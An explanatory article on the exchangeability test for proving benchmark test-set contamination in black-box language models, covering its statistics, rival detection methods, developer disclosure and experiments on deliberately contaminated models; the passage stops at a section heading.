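# The Exchangeability Test for Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models

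## Why contamination is hard to prove from outside

The exchangeability test is a statistical method for checking whether a language model's training data included a particular benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents the test for outsiders with only black-box access, who can query a model but cannot see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training data.

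A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and psychology. Benchmark makers traditionally released one part for training and reserved another, the test set, for the final measurement. This worked as long as the same people chose both parts. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, developers now assemble their own training data from the web, often without releasing it, while benchmark makers publish their test sets there too. Test set contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test examples in a model's training data.

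Test sets can leak into training data unintentionally. A crawler that collects pages from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and datasets, also picks up benchmark files. Licences do little to stop this. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, found copies of two language datasets, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, on Hugging Face although both licences forbid it. Some benchmarks also reuse text that was already public, as SQuAD does with Wikipedia. Evaluators can leak test sets too, since running a benchmark through a commercial model sends the questions to its developer, who may keep them for later training. Balloccu and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models within a year of release. OpenAI may have trained on far fewer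 of these samples than it received.

People use test scores to predict how a model will do on questions outside the test, and memorized answers make that prediction unreliable. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, according to *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* by Sainz, Campos and colleagues. The sample is small, but if the old and new problems were equally hard, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the old ones is 1 in 184,756. Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison because their examples were all released on the same day.

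### The statistical terms

Suppose a teacher sets ten true-or-false questions on a subject nobody in the class has studied, and one student gets nine right. The student may have seen the answer key or may have guessed. The *null hypothesis* is that the student guessed. Ten guesses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 11 of those give nine or more correct answers. So the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

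A teacher who accuses everyone who scores nine or ten will accuse about 1% of honest guessers. That share is the *false positive rate*. *Power* is how often the rule catches someone who did see the key. If a student remembers the key well enough to have a 90% chance of getting each answer right, the rule will catch them about 74% of the time. If they only glimpsed it and have a 60% chance on each answer, the rule will catch them less than 5% of the time, so a student who escapes accusation may still have cheated.

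The same quiz explains *log probability*. The probability that a guesser writes down one particular string of ten answers is one half multiplied by itself ten times. Products like that shrink fast, so statisticians take logarithms and add them instead: ten times −0.69, or −6.9. For a language model the sum runs over tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

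log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The closer the total is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model. Training raises the total for the training text, so a high total can be a clue that the model was trained on that text.

The teacher's calculation was possible because nobody had studied the subject, so an honest student could only guess, and a guesser's likely score is easy to calculate. If the class had studied for a month, a score of nine out of ten would prove nothing, because no formula gives the score an honest student would get after that much preparation. Outsiders who suspect that a language model was trained on a benchmark face this harder case. They have one model, and they need to know how it would have behaved if its developer had left the benchmark out of the training data.

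### What investigators could do in 2023

Developers can check for contamination directly, usually by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in the test set. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) lists some of the rules in use. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted an example as contaminated if it shared a single 13-gram with the training data. For PaLM, Google required 70% of an example's 8-grams to appear there. For Llama 2, Meta counted individual tokens as contaminated if they were part of a shared run of more than ten tokens.

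These cut-offs are conventions with no calculated false positive rate. Some matches don't indicate contamination. For example, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found that the overlap between a set of law-school admission questions and the Pile, a public training corpus, was a stock phrase about "a complete and accurate list". An n-gram search also misses translated or paraphrased test questions. The search requires the training data, so an outsider has to trust that the developer ran it on the right benchmarks and that the filter worked. Oren and colleagues point out that OpenAI's filtering for GPT-3 had a bug.

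Someone without access to the training data can still prompt a model to reproduce a dataset. Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first instances of several named datasets. For CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with the names of people, places and organizations marked, it reproduced the first training example and its labels perfectly. It could also produce examples from the test set, including annotation errors such as China labelled as a person, which are hard to explain unless the model had seen the file. For some other datasets, ChatGPT produced the right format and plausible document numbers, but the examples were made up, and Sainz and colleagues labelled these cases "suspicious". When Golchin and Surdeanu tried the same approach on GPT-4, all 14 dataset splits they checked came out as suspicious, probably because safety filters block requests for copyrighted text.

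Golchin and Surdeanu give the model the name of the dataset and split and the beginning of an example, then ask for the rest word for word. They repeat this for ten random examples and call the split contaminated if at least one completion matches exactly or at least two nearly match, with GPT-4 judging the matches. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation examples from AG News, WNLI and XSum. The verdicts agreed with those of two human experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5.

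The experts applied the same rule to the model's completions and did not know what was in OpenAI's training data either, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match, not that it detects contamination with near-perfect accuracy. It also doesn't show how often a model that never saw the dataset would produce a match. In one of the paper's own examples, from WNLI, the prompt describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and adds that "it" waited at the top. GPT-4 supplied the exact continuation, "The cat waited at the top," which many people who have never heard of WNLI would also write.

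The paper also has a version with a proper significance test, which compares completions with and without the dataset's name in the prompt. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that if including the name improves the completions, only contamination can explain it. That seems too strong, since a model could learn a dataset's style from papers that describe it. There is better evidence that the method can detect contamination when it exists. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, it produced at least one exact copy from each.

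Shi and colleagues use the model's token probabilities rather than its generated text. Their method, Min-K% Prob, is a form of *membership inference*, deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The tester obtains the log probability of every token in a passage and averages the lowest 20%. Unseen text tends to contain a few words that are very improbable under the model, and training text tends to contain fewer, so a high average suggests that the passage was in the training data.

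To measure how well this works, Shi and colleagues took 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have. The average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further on text seeded with examples from four benchmarks, and the average AUC was 0.86. Plain perplexity, which uses all the tokens instead of the least likely 20%, reached 0.84 in the same test. Reducing the learning rate tenfold, which makes each weight update smaller, cut the score on BoolQ from 0.91 to 0.64.

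A score needs a threshold before anyone can use it to accuse a developer. In a study of copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated 50 books ChatGPT was known to have memorized from 50 books first published in 2023. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this kind of calibration is unsound. New text differs from old text in topics, names and style, so a model can score the two differently regardless of its training data. The error rate on new books is therefore weak evidence of the error rate on old books that the developer left out.

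Even without a date gap, an outsider cannot measure the false positive rate. That would take models trained without the text in question, which an outsider cannot produce because the rest of the training data is secret and retraining costs far too much. Better scores would not fix this, and the scores have not improved much either. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that existing attacks largely stop working once evaluators remove the date gap. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives Min-K% an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58 on Wikipedia, general web pages and medical papers. It does well only on code from GitHub, at 0.74 to 0.83.

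### Asking developers to report it

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues think that because a developer holds the training data and chooses which benchmark scores to advertise, it should publish the overlap between training and test data next to each score, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals, or release the training data. They think black-box methods can serve as a sanity check on these reports but are a poor substitute for them, partly because a developer could fine-tune a model to avoid revealing what it was trained on.

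A study examined the flagship models of 30 developers in 2024 and found nine that met a low bar for disclosing overlap between training and test data. Four had open training data, and five had a published overlap analysis, whose quality the study did not grade. The other 21 had scores on public test sets but no adequate account of overlap. GPT-4 is among the nine, although Oren and colleagues had cited its release as one with no contamination study. That criticism looks too harsh, since OpenAI did publish an analysis based on matching strings of characters.

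Reporting also has weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Companies compute overlap in different ways, and training has several stages that even the developer may not have documented well. An attempt to get companies to adopt a single protocol drew interest from Writer, Meta and Cohere but stalled for lack of incentives. Outsiders also can't check the published figure unless the training data is open.

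Disclosure has not become common since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which is whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the datasets it uses to evaluate capabilities. No company did so adequately, including IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall. The two studies covered different models and used different criteria, so the change from nine to none does not reliably measure a decline in disclosure.

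Some developers do discuss the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety and capability report that accompanies the model) has a "Decontamination" section of about four pages, and the card for Opus 4.6 has one too. Two unofficial summaries cover the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Benchmark Contamination* says that some leakage is inevitable despite filtering, and *Section 6* says that Anthropic dropped one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. These disclosures are more candid than what most developers offered in 2023, but readers still have to take them on trust.

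### A test built on order

Zhang, Das and colleagues describe some ways outsiders can still prove that a model was trained on their text. One works when the text was chosen at random before the developer collected it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article it posts. If a model wasn't trained on an article, that article's number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the model's ranking of all possible numbers. A test that reports training only when the real number ranks in the top 1% therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%. The newspaper has to plan ahead to use this method, and the makers of most existing benchmarks did not.

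Oren and colleagues had already found a substitute for the random number in existing benchmarks, which is the order of the examples in the public file. If that order is arbitrary, a model trained without the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than shuffled versions. A clearly higher probability for the published order is therefore evidence that the file was in the training data. The test requires log probabilities for text the tester chooses, which many commercial services don't provide.

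Yonatan Oren, Nicole Meister, Niladri Chatterji and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University and Faisal Ladhak of Columbia University released the paper in October 2023, the same month as Min-K% Prob. Both papers appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, where Oren and colleagues gave theirs as an oral presentation. It received one of 11 honorable mentions, behind five outstanding papers, and the awards committee, Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, called the method "simple yet elegant". In their slides, Oren and colleagues described earlier work such as Golchin and Surdeanu's as promising but without provable guarantees. They claimed "provable guarantees" for their own test in the first draft and changed this to "exact false positive guarantees" in the abstract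 of the conference version.

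## The theory: what a preference for one order proves

### Exchangeability

The guarantee against false positives depends on how a benchmark's makers arrived at the order of their file. A dataset is *exchangeable* if every ordering of its examples was equally likely to be the published one. For a benchmark of n examples x₁, …, xₙ, this means that

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n))

for every permutation π, which is a rule for rearranging the n positions. P is the probability that the makers would produce that particular file, so it has nothing to do with the language model.

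A dataset is exchangeable if every order of its examples is equally likely. This is true when the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is a separate random draw from the same source. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. The cards in a well-shuffled deck aren't independent, because a card that has been drawn can't be drawn again, but every order of the deck is equally likely. A file sorted by topic or date isn't exchangeable.

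The null hypothesis is that the model, θ, is statistically independent of the benchmark, X. Here seq(X) is the text formed by joining the examples in their canonical order, the order of the public file, and seq(X_π) is the text formed by joining them after a random shuffle. Oren and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that if the dataset is exchangeable and the null hypothesis is true, log p_θ(seq(X)) and log p_θ(seq(X_π)) have the same distribution.

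Shuffling a file whose order was already random doesn't change the probability of each possible file, so seq(X) and seq(X_π) have the same distribution. Since the model is independent of the benchmark, and the tester shuffles without regard to the model, the pairs (θ, seq(X)) and (θ, seq(X_π)) also have the same distribution. The log probability is a fixed function of the model and the text, so its values on the two pairs have the same distribution too.

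The argument holds whatever the model's size, design or training data. The shuffled files supply the comparison that earlier methods lacked, and anyone can make as many as they like.

### What training on the file changes

A language model assigns a probability to each example given the examples before it, so training on the file makes x₂ more probable right after x₁, x₃ more probable right after x₂, and so on. The canonical order contains all of these consecutive pairs, while a random shuffle keeps very few of them.

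Suppose a benchmark file lists three examples in the order A, B, C. A model that never saw the file gives each example a log probability of −50 in any position, so all six orders total −150. A model trained on the file gives an example −45 when it comes right after the example that preceded it in the file, and −50 otherwise. The canonical order ABC now totals −140. BCA and CAB each keep one adjacent pair from the file and total −145, and the other three orders stay at −150.

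Now suppose the model saw A, B and C in three unrelated documents and memorized each so well that it scores −30 in any position. All six orders total −90, so the canonical order has no advantage. Memorized content cancels out because the test compares the benchmark only with rearrangements of itself. The test therefore doesn't flag a model merely because the questions are easy or familiar, but a model that has memorized every answer can still pass.

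### The permutation test

The simplest version of the test is a permutation test, which compares a statistic on the real order with its values on random orders. The tester scores the canonical order, then shuffles the whole file m times and scores each shuffle. If b of the shuffles score at least as high as the canonical order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the published order and each of the m shuffles are random draws from all possible orderings of the file. The published order's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the chance that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%.

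This argument uses slightly more than Proposition 1, which compares the canonical order with one shuffle at a time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives a full proof and shows that the set of allowed shuffles has to form a group. In a group, undoing one allowed shuffle and then applying another always gives an allowed shuffle. The set of all permutations is a group. A tester who hoped for a sharper contrast and used only shuffles that move every example from its original place would lose the guarantee.

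The added ones in the formula count the published order as one of the possible orderings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that geneticists often reported b/m without them, which understates the p-value by about 1/m and can make it zero. A study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would then get about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove these false positives, because a p-value of zero stays zero when multiplied.

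The formula in the paper by Oren and colleagues counts only shuffles that score strictly higher than the canonical order, so it leaves out ties. (The sentence that introduces the formula says "lower", which is a slip.) Ties are rare with long texts, but they occur, for instance, when a shuffle only swaps two identical examples. Counting them is the safe choice, and Hemerik and Goeman's proof covers the version of the test that does so. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, count ties and use 10,000 shuffles.

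With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), however strongly the model prefers the canonical order. With 19 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05, and a single shuffle that scores as high raises it to 0.10. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 shuffles, and reaching one in a billion takes about a billion, and the model has to score the entire file again for each one. Auditors who check many benchmarks need small p-values to correct for the number of tests, so they need a lot of computation.

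Another weakness is that the test detects contamination only if the model gives the canonical order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle. Models give some orders higher probability for reasons unrelated to training on the file. For example, two near-identical questions make each other more probable when they are adjacent, so a shuffle that happens to put them together gets a higher probability. A few such shuffles can hide a real but modest preference for the canonical order.

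### The sharded test

Oren and colleagues' main test replaces the single ranking with many small comparisons. The notation here is n for the number of examples, r for the number of shards (blocks of neighbouring examples) and m for the number of shuffles per shard. The test runs as follows:

1. Cut the file into r shards without changing the order. If n doesn't divide evenly, the first few shards get one extra example each. A file of 1,010 examples in 50 shards gives ten shards of 21 and forty of 20.
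2. Score each shard in its canonical order.
3. Shuffle the examples inside the shard m times, score each shuffle and take the average.
4. Subtract the average from the canonical score. For shard i this gives a difference sᵢ, which is positive if the model prefers the canonical order to a typical shuffle.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on the r differences, to see whether their mean is further above zero than chance would explain.

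The t-test divides the mean of the differences by its standard error:

t = mean(s) / (sd(s) / √r),

where sd(s) is the standard deviation of the differences, computed with r − 1 in the denominator. The p-value is the chance of a t at least this large under Student's t-distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The test is one-sided because training on the file should raise the canonical score, so a preference for the shuffles doesn't count as evidence.

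Suppose a file has five shards and the differences are 3, 1, 2.5, 0.5 and 3. Their mean is 2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 5.5, so the variance is 5.5/4 = 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.17. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.52. So t is about 3.8, and with four degrees of freedom the p-value is just under 0.01.

The consistency of the differences across shards matters as much as their size. If the differences were 9, −1, 0, 1 and 1, the mean would still be 2, but most of it would come from one shard. The standard error would be about 1.8, t about 1.1 and the p-value about 0.16.

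Shuffling every shard m times takes about as much compute as shuffling the whole file m times, because the model processes the same amount of text. But the p-value no longer has a floor of 1/(m + 1). It can become extremely small if the canonical order scores a little better than average in shard after shard, even if it never outscores all the shuffles in any one shard.

Some shards are longer than a model's context length, the number of tokens it can take in at once. Oren and colleagues score these shards in overlapping windows, each starting half a context length after the previous one. Without the overlap, the first example in each later window would be scored without the example before it, which the test needs as context. With a context length of 2,048 tokens, the first window scores tokens 1 to 2,048. The second covers tokens 1,025 to 3,072 but adds only the scores of tokens 2,049 to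 3,072, so each newly scored token has at least 1,024 tokens of context. They found that a larger overlap made no significant difference.

### How strong the guarantees are

The permutation test's guarantee is exact. If the null hypothesis is true and the benchmark is exchangeable, the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most α for any number of examples and shuffles. The word "exact" in the abstract of Oren and colleagues' conference paper fits this test. The sharded test, which the paper mostly uses, has a weaker guarantee. By Theorem 2, its false positive rate approaches α in the limit for i.i.d. examples whose scores have finite variance.

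The paper is unclear about which limit this is. Oren and colleagues write it as m → ∞, and in their description of the algorithm m is the number of shuffles. But the number of shards has to grow, because the proof relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities comes close to a normal distribution. More shuffles improve the estimate of each shard's average but leave the t-test with the same number of differences. Oren and colleagues probably mixed up the symbols, since their experiments section uses m for shards and r for shuffles.

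With too few shards, the test can produce more false positives than intended. As an extreme case, suppose that for an uncontaminated model each difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With five shards, all five differences are +1 in one run out of 32 on average. The standard deviation is then zero and t is infinite, so the test rejects at any level. A test set to a 1% false positive rate would actually have a rate of about 3%. Five shards keep the arithmetic simple in an example, but a real test needs more.

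The t-test can work without the i.i.d. assumption. If every order of the file was equally likely, then once you know which examples landed in which shard, the orders inside the shards are independent of one another and each shard's difference still averages zero. This is enough for the t-test when there are many shards and none dominates. Oren and colleagues suggest that a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables could replace the i.i.d. assumption, and that known bounds on how fast averages become normal could provide a guarantee for finite samples. A tester who wants an exact result can also add up the canonical scores of the shards and compare the sum with sums from shuffled shards. Shuffles within shards form a group, so the permutation test applies, but the p-value again cannot fall below 1/(m + 1).

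### What a rejection establishes

If the benchmark is exchangeable, a small p-value is evidence that the model depends on the benchmark, specifically on the order of its examples. Oren and colleagues claim more strongly in their conference slides that a preference for the canonical order "must result from contamination". That is true of a real preference, but the test can also reject by chance when the model has no such preference, at a rate the tester chooses in advance.

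Dependence could arise without training on the file itself. Zhang, Das and colleagues raise this problem for training-data tests in general, with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the alternatives, because it appears so often in reviews, on fan sites and on Wikipedia. This objection applies much less to benchmark order, because hardly anyone writes down question 412 of a benchmark right after question 411 unless they are copying the file. The remaining indirect routes, such as a developer training on the logs of an evaluator who sent the questions in file order, are mostly contamination too.

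A rejection doesn't show that the model's benchmark score is too high. Some public test files contain questions without answers, and a model could memorize their order without learning anything that helps it answer them. Even when the answers leak, the effect on scores varies widely. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that scores rise with the size of the model and the number of copies of the test set in its training data. It also cites work by Bordt and colleagues that found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are common among frontier systems. Measuring inflation requires other evidence, such as the model's performance on new questions of equal difficulty.

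The test assumes that the examples are exchangeable, which nobody can verify from the file alone. If a benchmark groups several questions about the same passage, each question makes the next more probable, so even a model that never saw the file will prefer the canonical order. Xu and colleagues got a significant result on a medical benchmark, but a model with no known medical training reproduced it, and they attribute the result to the grouping of examples in the file.

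Benchmark makers can remove the doubt by shuffling the examples at random before release and saying so, as Oren and colleagues urge. Shuffling after release doesn't help, because the model may have trained on the earlier version. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that the same logic can give very strong evidence when the tester controls the shuffle. They test whether one model derives from another, using the tendency of models to give higher probability to text from late in training. A developer who shuffled its training data can check whether a suspect model tends to give higher probability to examples that came later in that order. If the suspect model is independent of the training run, this pattern will appear only by chance, whatever the data contain. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia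 and OLMo, two families of open models, the p-value was on the order of one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

### What can escape the test

A high p-value doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. The guarantee doesn't cover the test's power, which depends on how much the model memorized. In the experiments on deliberately contaminated models, the test usually missed files that appeared only once in the training data.

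Some kinds of exposure do not make a model prefer the benchmark's original order. Training data may contain paraphrases, translations or other items with the same meaning as the test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *soft contamination*, treat such items as a form of contamination. Training data may also contain the sources used to build the benchmark, such as the professional exams behind MMLU. If only scattered questions leaked, the training data contains few consecutive questions whose order the model could memorize.

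Reordering is probably the most important gap. Developers usually shuffle their training data, which preserves the benchmark's order if the whole file is in one document, but not if each question is a separate training example, as is common in fine-tuning data. In the second case, the model can learn every question and answer, as when A, B and C each scored −30, but the test will flag it no more often than it flags a clean model.

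Oren and colleagues designed the test for what they call "benign" contamination, where a test set slips through a developer's filters by accident. They note that no test can guarantee detection if a developer wants to hide contamination. A developer could store an encrypted copy of the benchmark in the model's weights, making the model depend on the benchmark in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with full access to the weights. Shuffling the questions before training would be a simpler way to evade this test.

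## Controlled experiments: catching contamination planted on purpose

Measuring the test's power requires experiments on a model whose training data is known exactly, so Oren and colleagues trained their own model and planted test sets in its training data.

### The main experiment

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It was trained in one pass over 20.2 billion tokens of text, nearly all from Wikipedia. Oren and colleagues took ten test sets from standard benchmarks, cut most of them to 1,000 examples or fewer, and inserted each one into the training data between 1 and 100 times. This number is the test set's duplication count.

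They shuffled each test set before inserting it and treated the shuffled order as the canonical order, so the experiment satisfies the exchangeability assumption.

The planted text was about 19 million tokens, or just under 0.1% of the training data. The paper's appendix seems to count words rather than tokens, so the true share was probably a little higher. Fifty copies of a set of law questions from MMLU made up more than half of the planted text, while the single copy of BoolQ was about one part in 180,000 of the training data.

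The sharded test used 50 shards with 51 shuffles each, and the permutation test used 100 shuffles of the whole file. The table gives the p-values. An entry of 1e-38 means the p-value was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

| Test set | Examples | Copies | Permutation test | Sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
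| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 1.96e-11 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3.43e-13 |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 1e-38 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | 0.009 | 1e-38 |
| MMLU professional psychology | 611 | 50 | 0.009 | 1e-38 |
| MMLU professional law | 1,533 | 50 | 0.009 | 1e-38 |
| MMLU high school psychology | 544 | 100 | 0.009 | 1e-38 |

Both tests detected all seven test sets with ten or more copies and none of the three with a single copy, but the sharded test gives stronger evidence. With 100 shuffles, the permutation test's p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 0.0099, and every test set it detected has that minimum value. An auditor who checks 50 benchmarks and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 50 needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. At that threshold, the sharded test would still flag all seven test sets, while the permutation test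 would flag none. The permutation test would need about 50 billion shuffles to match the sharded result on MNLI.

The p-value depends on more than the number of copies. The three test sets with ten copies all had 1,000 examples, but their p-values range from about one in 50 billion to effectively zero. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The planted copies suited the test because each was a complete file with its examples in order. Oren and colleagues told their reviewers that a search of the Pile had turned up numerous small datasets with their examples in order, including a list of news headlines from the code repository of a text-annotation tool. Their replies are reprinted in *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions built from peer reviews. The search shows that whole files get into training data, but not how often that happens compared with leaks of scattered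 questions.

### How many copies it takes

Oren and colleagues trained a second model to study duplication counts between one and ten. Its training data included eight of the test sets, two each at one, two, four and seven copies. The test again could not reliably detect a single copy. It began to detect some test sets at two and four copies, and Oren and colleagues put the detection threshold at around four.

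In their conference slides, Oren and colleagues give the detection rate for two to four copies as "around 50%". With two test sets at each count, that is about two of four test sets, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The threshold is also specific to this model. Larger models tend to memorize more, so the test may detect contamination in them with fewer copies.

Missing a single copy matters less if one copy barely affects a model's benchmark score, as Magar and Schwartz found in work that Oren and colleagues cite. The test would then mainly miss contamination that does little harm.

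More recent evidence makes this less reassuring. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. Scores rose with more copies and larger models. Even one copy reduced the model's loss (its average prediction error per token) on the test set below the level they estimated unlimited training on the clean data would reach, though lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect of contamination, and long solutions were much harder to memorize than short ones.

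### Choosing the number of shards and shuffles

A tester has to choose how many shards to use and how many times to shuffle each one. Oren and colleagues varied both on the six test sets with 1,000 examples. The test worked best with 10 to 20 shards and got worse as their number rose towards 200.

Counting neighbours explains most of this. With 1,000 examples in 50 shards of 20, the canonical order contains 950 pairs of neighbours within shards, and a random shuffle preserves about 48 of them by chance. With 200 shards of five, there are only 800 pairs, and a shuffle preserves about 160. Smaller shards therefore make the shuffles more like the canonical order, which leaves less for the test to detect. With very few shards, however, the t-test has too few differences to work with.

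More shuffles help at first, but the gains are small after about 25 per shard. If the original order is no more likely under the model than a shuffled one, the variance of each shard's difference is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles. This factor is 2 with one shuffle and 1.04 with 25, so adding more shuffles beyond 25 could cut the standard error by at most another 2%.

The main experiment used 50 shards, which was not the best setting. Oren and colleagues kept the same settings throughout to avoid p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result).

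### Comparison with Min-K% Prob

A reviewer complained that the paper lacked a baseline, so Oren and colleagues ran Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of a passage's least likely tokens, on the same model. They took 100 passages of 512 tokens from each test set and counted how many the method flagged. They chose the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate, using five test sets that were in the model's training data and five that were not.

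Min-K% Prob flagged 3% of passages from BoolQ and 2% from HellaSwag (one copy each in the training data), which is no more than one would expect from clean text. It flagged 100% of passages from MNLI (10 copies), 90% from the law questions (50 copies) and 74% from high school psychology (100 copies).

Oren and colleagues concluded that their test "matches or exceeds" Min-K% Prob. On these five test sets, "matches" seems fairer, because a tester using Min-K% Prob who expected about 5% of clean passages to be flagged would also have suspected the last three test sets and not the first two. The order test's advantage is that it needs no examples of known contamination to set a threshold.

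### The single-copy problem

Oren and colleagues left open whether any test can reliably detect a single copy of a test set. They released their contaminated models and test sets so that others could try, and promised a leaderboard for methods that produce valid p-values. According to the project's README, the release also includes models with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same twelve additional planted files. Six of these files were inserted once and six twice, and the largest has 22,434 examples. Researchers can use these models to study the effects of model size and file size separately.

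The README lists the leaderboard as "soon to come". Nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge, but this is hard to confirm without a public record of attempts.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain why weak contamination is so hard to find. They consider tests that give each benchmark item its own score, such as its average loss or its Min-K% value, rather than tests based on order. They show that detectability depends on the product

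f × ρ × √N

where f is the fraction of items the model saw in training, N is the number of items tested, and ρ measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. More exactly, let L be how many times more likely an outcome is for a seen item than for an unseen one. Then ρ² is the average of (L − 1)² over unseen items. If training left no trace, L is always 1 and ρ is zero. When the product is close to zero, no test of these outcomes can flag contaminated models much more often than clean ones.

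In practice a tester has a particular score rather than ρ itself. Shihab and colleagues define the score's efficacy, e, as the gap between its averages on seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. Efficacy can't exceed ρ. The number of items needed is then approximately

N ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / (f × e))²

where z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the false positive rate and power the tester wants. For a 5% false positive rate and 80% power they add up to about 2.49. If a model saw a fifth of the items and the efficacy is 0.5, the test needs about 620 items. If it saw a tenth of them, the test needs about 2,500, because halving the fraction quadruples the number.

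The formula is unreliable when it recommends a small sample. In one experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained Pythia-160M further on half of a set of Wikipedia passages and measured an efficacy of 2.41. To detect a mixture in which the model had seen one passage in five, the formula recommended 27 passages, or 30 after allowing for the limited number of clean passages available for comparison. With 30 passages, the test's power was 67% instead of the intended 80%.

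In a later round, they tried nine combinations of model and text in which the seen and unseen passages were hard to tell apart without the model. The sample size recommended by the formula was too small in all nine, with power between 1% and 74%. They suspect that the normal approximation is inaccurate in small samples and that the test itself is conservative, but they did not separate the two causes. Simulating the actual test instead gave sample sizes with power between 78.5% and 92% in eight of the nine cases, and gave no recommendation in the ninth.

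These results don't transfer directly to the order test, which Shihab and colleagues planned but did not run. The arithmetic is similar, though, because the sharded test's t statistic grows with the square root of the number of shards. With 50 shards, 80% power at the 5% level requires an average difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

The p-value of 0.156 for BoolQ corresponds to an average of about 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If it was a real trace of the single copy, detecting it with 80% power would take about 300 shards of the same length, or 6,000 examples. The original BoolQ file that Oren and colleagues later used for audits has 3,270 examples. Cutting the same file into more shards wouldn't help, because each shard would contain fewer neighbouring examples.

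Shihab and colleagues also tested how the form of contamination affects item scores. They trained Pythia-160M further on text containing four copies of each of 200 SQuAD questions, then measured how far the scores of these questions shifted relative to those of unseen questions. Measured against the spread of the clean model's scores, the average shift over five training runs was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words scrambled. The shift was indistinguishable from zero when the training text included only the answers. A test of item scores can therefore detect paraphrases, which the order test isn't designed to do, but it can miss leaked answers.

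### Marking a benchmark before release

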